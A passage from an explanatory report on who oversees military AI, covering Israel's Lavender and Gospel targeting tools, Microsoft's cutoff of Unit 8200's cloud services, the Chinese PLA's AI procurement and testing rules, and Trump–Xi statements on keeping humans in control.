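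In earlier wars, +972 Magazine's sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence against each one. In a second decision, Israeli commanders extended these home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing. Analysts could not investigate tens of thousands of people by the old method, so the army made Lavender, which had previously only assisted them, the main source of names.

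Junior officers made some of the remaining choices. Because the number of attacks had fallen, one source added about 1,200 people, "totally of my own accord", to a system that alerted the army when a target came home.

Commanders could also tighten the rules quickly. B. said that after about a week they cut the allowance from 15 civilians to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home. They later raised it again. By comparison, a general said that in the American campaign against the Islamic State, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

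The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets. They gave reasons including American pressure, a wish to save bombs and the destruction of most homes in Gaza. None of the sources mentioned a failed test or a legal ruling.

### Why in-house software meets fewer checks

When soldiers write software for their own unit, there is no procurement contract. Germany's budget committee would have nothing to vote on, and a procurement office could not make payment conditional on independent test data. The cost is mostly salaries and computers, which a legislator would struggle to find in an intelligence budget. There is also no supplier to attach terms of use, as Anthropic did with Claude.

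The tools are less certain to escape legal review, since Israel does review new weapons, but a lawyer might conclude that a database is not a weapon. Under Buchan's broader reading of the rules, the tools would need a review whatever the army called them.

Software developed in-house can still be scrutinised. Britain's JSP 936 applies from the first research on a system, whoever develops it. In-house development also lets developers work beside analysts and fix faults as soon as the analysts report them. B. also argued for automation on the grounds that a statistical system deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That argument is fair when applied to angry soldiers acting alone, but the army's older procedure had required several kinds of evidence before anyone approved a strike on a home.

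### Who could have refused

The defence ministry's research directorate, known as Mafat, funds and manages military technology, much of it from Israeli companies. In January 2025, more than a year after the reported approval of Lavender, the ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration within Mafat to lead development and buying across the forces. Neither body is publicly known to have tested Lavender or the Gospel, or to have had the power to stop intelligence officers from using them.

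Military lawyers were closer to the decisions. An officer who served in a target operations room told +972 Magazine that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths per strike. If so, the lawyers agreed when they could have refused. The army says its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war, and that it examines exceptional incidents. Those examinations concern individual strikes, so the army could easily miss a fault that Lavender repeated across hundreds of them.

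The Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the army and intelligence services, largely in closed session. Its members also sit on the joint committee that approves the defence budget, and the government needs its consent for emergency call-ups of reservists. These are real powers, but members would have been very unlikely to block a call-up in October 2023 over a software test. The committee is not publicly known to have restricted either tool.

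In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court allowed targeted killings in some cases, but required thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and an independent investigation afterwards. A 20-second check of someone's voice would be hard to defend under that standard. But a petitioner would need evidence of how the army chose a particular target, and that evidence is secret. The court is also reluctant to interfere in operations during a war. In 2018 it rejected a challenge to the army's rules for opening fire at protesters on the Gaza border. It has issued no public ruling on Lavender or the Gospel.

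Public criticism has occasionally changed how the army attacks. In 2002 an Israeli one-ton bomb killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehade, his wife and daughter, and 14 other civilians. After an outcry in Israel and abroad, the army used a much smaller bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, and they escaped. Commanders may have concluded that restraint lets targets escape.

### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

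The army relied on outside companies for computing power. In July 2024 the commander of its computing centre said that it used Amazon's cloud service and AI tools from Microsoft and Google, according to Dawn. The Associated Press found that the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems, Fortune reported. Microsoft could therefore refuse to process some of the intelligence even though it did not control the targeting software.

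In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence "to date" that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources. Some of the sources said the unit used the calls to find bombing targets, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025).

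Microsoft opened a new inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the defence ministry because Microsoft bans the mass surveillance of civilians. Smith wrote in the message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), that the company had examined only its own business records because it does not read customers' data. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see.

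Microsoft could switch the service off because it ran on the company's own computers, unlike the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, sees the decision as a sign of technology companies' growing power to limit state surveillance. But Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the system, which had by then been running for about three years.

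### What happened to the data

Within days of the August article, the unit appears to have moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, according to a Guardian report quoted by IMI (2025). Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the army commented, and there is no public confirmation that the data arrived there. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, cites only press reports of the planned transfer.

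The cutoff still had some effect, and it hampered a criminal prosecution. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described US court filings in the case of a man accused of joining the 7 October attack. A representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings of the man's calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked them. The Shin Bet had already given the FBI copies of six of the recordings. Israel had apparently not moved all its data elsewhere.

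Microsoft still sells the defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It has promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and has given employees an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. It is also changing how it manages staff with foreign security clearances. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left around the same time.

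A similar refusal would be harder for Amazon or Google, which supply the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion cloud contract called Project Nimbus. Israel feared that foreign courts would order the companies to hand over its data, and demanded that they use a secret code to warn it of such orders, according to a Guardian investigation summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The Guardian also reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if its use breaks their usual terms. Trump's June 2026 memorandum seeks similar protection for American forces.

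## China's military AI purchases: party control and what tender notices show

The Communist Party commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping has chaired since 2012. The PLA buys some of its AI through public tenders, so researchers abroad have been able to count thousands of small purchases, but they know much less about the large ones.

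### Who decides

The state's military commission has the same members as the party's. The constitution gives the chairman personally overall responsibility for its work. Unlike the Pentagon or the defence ministries in Berlin and London, China's defence ministry mainly handles diplomacy and public statements.

| Body | Role in military AI |
|---|---|
| Central Military Commission | Sets strategy, approves major programs, appoints senior officers |
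| Its Equipment Development Department | Plans equipment, issues military standards, oversees buying and testing |
| Its Science and Technology Commission | Advises on and guides early research |
| Army, navy, air force and rocket force | Say what they need and run many of their own purchases |
| State arms firms, universities and private companies | Decide whether to bid |
| National People's Congress | Approves the total defence budget and passes defence laws |

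Any of the military bodies can turn down a system, but they are all in one chain of command, and Xi can reverse any refusal.

The National People's Congress, China's parliament, has little influence on these purchases. The constitution makes the commission's chairman responsible to it, and in theory it could write a testing rule into law, but its full session meets for only about a week each March and has never rejected a budget. In 2025 it approved defence spending of about 1.78 trillion yuan ($246 billion). The government published that figure without a breakdown by program, so a deputy who wanted to question a targeting program could not find it in the budget.

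In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined the PLA's space, cyber and network units. Three new forces replaced it, each directly under the Central Military Commission. One of them, the Information Support Force, runs the networks and data that military AI depends on. The change removed a layer of command between Xi and those networks, which could make it easier to impose one technical standard on all the services. There is no public sign that safety was a reason for the change.

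Xi has also removed many of the officials who bought the PLA's weapons. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about corrupt purchasing since October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, lost his post as defence minister three months later. The party expelled him for bribery in 2024. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, who had run the department before Li. By then only Xi and one general remained of the commission's seven members in 2022.

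The purges seem to have delayed big contracts more than small ones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the arms revenues of China's largest military companies fell by 10% in 2024, as corruption cases led officials to postpone or cancel major orders. Published AI contracts kept growing over the same period. The purges could improve safety by deterring officials from taking bribes to accept faulty products, but officials who have watched their superiors disappear may be afraid to report that a favoured program has failed a test.

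### What the tender notices show

Much of the public evidence on particular purchases comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used more models to extract the winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They counted any contract that supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, a broad definition that includes virtual reality and logistics systems as well as drones.

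Other methods give very different counts. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders since 2020 by searching for two Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence". CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning*, used 343 contracts from April to November 2020. The later CSET study covers three times as many months and selects contracts differently, so the eightfold difference between the two CSET counts doesn't show that purchases grew eightfold.

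Growth within the newer data is more modest. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (McFaul and colleagues give 16%). The value of the awards rose by 12.5%.

Most contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That two-year total is not much more than the $480 million ceiling on Palantir's first production contract for the Maven Smart System. China probably spends far more than this on military AI, and the sample is missing the expensive programs.

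In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Top winner | Total published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
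| Universities and research institutes | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Of the 338 firms, 243 report no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state firms won the more valuable contracts. McFaul and colleagues caution that many of the apparently private firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Each type of supplier won a little over 60% of the contracts it was recorded as bidding for, but competition is hard to measure because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders and so omit many losing bids.

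Contract titles show how close some of this work is to combat. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to help swarms of underwater drones reorganise their missions. iFlytek Digital, which is closely linked to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". A state-owned drone maker won another to develop measures for verifying how well a drone's sensors detect things. So the PLA pays for testing, though the title does not show what score the sensors must reach or what happens if they miss it.

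### What the PLA asks for, and what secrecy removes

Requests for proposals contain more detail than award notices, because bidders need to know what the buyer wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to predict political events from news and social media, to combine intelligence about targets, and to spot American ships and submarines. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many projects had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was buying experiments. A request does not show that the PLA received a working product.

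Neither study includes classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only or single-supplier contracts that the PLA does not publish. A targeting program might therefore begin with a public $200,000 contract for a prototype and continue with an unpublished order for the whole army. The public record would then omit the decision to field the program, which is where a safety requirement would matter most.

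The requests are no longer online, and CSET quotes them without identifying individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation. Much of this research is also meant to inform American export controls. It contains a lot of detail about who supplies the PLA and with which chips, but little about how the PLA tests what it buys.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

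The PLA has started to buy tools built on commercial language models. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that specified models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Reuters found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen (carried by the Taipei Times, 2025).

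*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory in April 2026, drew on three years of documents and described requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. The observatory is part of CSET, which had not yet published its full study of these purchases. Intelligence analysis is one likely use. Recorded Future (2025), a commercial security firm, judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese arms makers had adapted Chinese and foreign models for that purpose.

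These purchases give the model's developer very little leverage. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a military contractor can download one and run it on its own computers without asking DeepSeek, which may not know the project exists. Anthropic, by contrast, had a contract it could cite when the Pentagon wanted to drop the company's limits.

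Hardware makers have not had much more control. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, joined several foreign companies in 2022 in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots. CSET has since found procurement documents requesting Unitree's robotic dogs. The PLA may want them to carry supplies, but Unitree's pledge does not stop a soldier from mounting a rifle on one after the PLA buys it. Companies can decline to bid, but no Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused military work and defended the refusal in court, as Anthropic did.

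### Official doctrine on "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, which added machines; informatisation, which added networks and data; and "intelligentization", which adds AI and other new technology to speed up decisions and make attacks more precise. The government's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon".

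Probasco and colleagues link the idea to two concepts in PLA doctrine. In system destruction warfare, the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. In multi-domain precision warfare, it would use AI to help find the weak points to strike. Their account relies partly on the Pentagon's reading of Chinese texts. The commission issued a new basic text on joint operations in 2020 but has not made it public, so foreign analysts work from textbooks, speeches and newspapers, which do not bind Chinese commanders.

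China's clearest official statements on human control are in diplomatic papers. In 2021 it told other governments that humans should keep control of weapons that use AI and be able to suspend them at any time. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features that define them:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any stage of the mission;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
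- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn to behave in ways that humans did not expect.

Many analysts read the proposal as making a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. Hardly any military would want to build such a weapon. Under this reading, a drone that picks its own target would be acceptable as long as it had an off switch. China has not published a directive that requires its own officers to follow these positions or names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon.

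China's representative took a similar position when China and the United States both declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China promised to "advance military intelligentization", avoid an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. The promise of transparency is hard to reconcile with the disappearance of the tender documents.

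### Military authors who worry about control

Some Chinese military writers are more cautious than the official plans. Sam Bresnick, a co-author of both CSET tender studies, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers doubted that the PLA had good enough data, networks and testing for AI, and some worried that commanders could not trust systems they did not understand. In July 2025 a commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill people indiscriminately and called for research on the law and ethics of using them.

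The PLA is short of combat data because it has not fought a major war since 1979. It relies largely on exercises and simulations, whereas Ukraine can train its software on recordings of real strikes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an article in which the CSET researchers discuss this shortage and warn that too much automation could escalate a crisis.

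The party probably would not let its newspaper print these concerns if it considered them disloyal. But a signed commentary is its author's opinion, even in an official paper, and some authors may be arguing for more research money. No public document shows that such an article delayed a purchase or changed a contract.

### Party control as a source of safety rules

The Chinese Communist Party has its own strong reasons to want AI that follows orders. It has insisted since Mao's time that it commands the army, and a weapon that attacks without orders breaches that principle. If Xi required every autonomous weapon to have a tested means of shutdown, the rule would apply to every service and supplier, and no parliament or court could weaken it.

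This interest covers only some of the dangers, however. A drone that starts a fight with the US Navy on its own would threaten the leadership directly, but the party has less reason to look for faults that would not, such as a drone mistaking a farm truck for a tank while following orders.

Party control can also increase reliance on software. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values AI decision aids partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. Those same officers would have to notice when the software is wrong. A commander would take a considerable personal risk by overruling software that superiors trust more than the commander's own judgment.

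### Military standards and testing

Standards are a more practical route for a safety requirement. The Equipment Development Department issues national military standards (GJB), and military buyers often require suppliers to hold certificates under them. A GJB rule on independent test data or maximum error rates could bind hundreds of companies before they wrote any software. The existing certificates for quality management and software development mainly show that a company works methodically, and do not measure how often its model makes errors such as mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher.

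The PLA also has rules on testing equipment, signed by Xi, that took effect in February 2022. The official summary describes performance tests, then operational tests, then checks on equipment in service. On paper, the in-service checks could catch a drone whose behaviour changes after an update. But the rules are weaker evidence than they could be, because the PLA publishes no results and it is unclear whether the rules cover a decision aid bought as a three-month experiment. The department that oversees the testing also helps to plan the equipment, a conflict of interest that also exists in the Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence. Unlike in the US and Britain, no auditor, Chinese or foreign, publishes even a critical summary of the testing.

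### What Trump and Xi said about human control

Foreign governments cannot put conditions on Chinese purchases, but they can ask Xi for a commitment that he would impose from above. American presidents have sought such commitments since 2024.

| Meeting | What the leaders reportedly agreed or said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements by both governments |
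| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular AI talks and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Xi's words in China's official account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary, on television |

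Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it quotes Trump only as favouring cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

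Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. China's written account records no such agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

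Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. His phrase "any military decisions" would cover even a single drone choosing a single truck. In the same interview, he said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Under that narrower version, a general could order a large attack and let software choose thousands of individual targets. Bessent does not run the armed forces, so he may not have chosen his words carefully.

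Even the broader version would require little. American officers were involved throughout the opening attack on Iran, and a missile still hit the school in Minab. A person can be involved without having the time to check a target or the information to reject it. Neither country could easily verify the other's compliance, because a drone that waits for an operator's consent looks the same from outside as one that does not.

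The Lima statement is narrower and firmer because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing, and their leaders already had strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves. The US Senate's draft defence bill would make a similar rule binding on the Pentagon, but China has published no equivalent law.

### The incident channel

The September agreements may be more useful than the statements made in Shenzhen. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely apart from the American use of "super intelligence". A channel between the two governments would let officials quickly ask whether an attack or intrusion was deliberate. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A Chinese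 commander whose drone had strayed could then say so before the other side fired back. But a channel works only if someone answers, and it would not make the drone more reliable.

Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments are unlikely, but that talks could produce minimum technical standards for AI decision aids. Experts have begun some of the groundwork in unofficial talks. At a recent round, Chinese and American participants compared what each side means by "loss of control" and worked through cases in which AI systems behaved inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

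Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they want Bessent's version to guide anyone's purchases, they will need to put it in a joint text and define "major".
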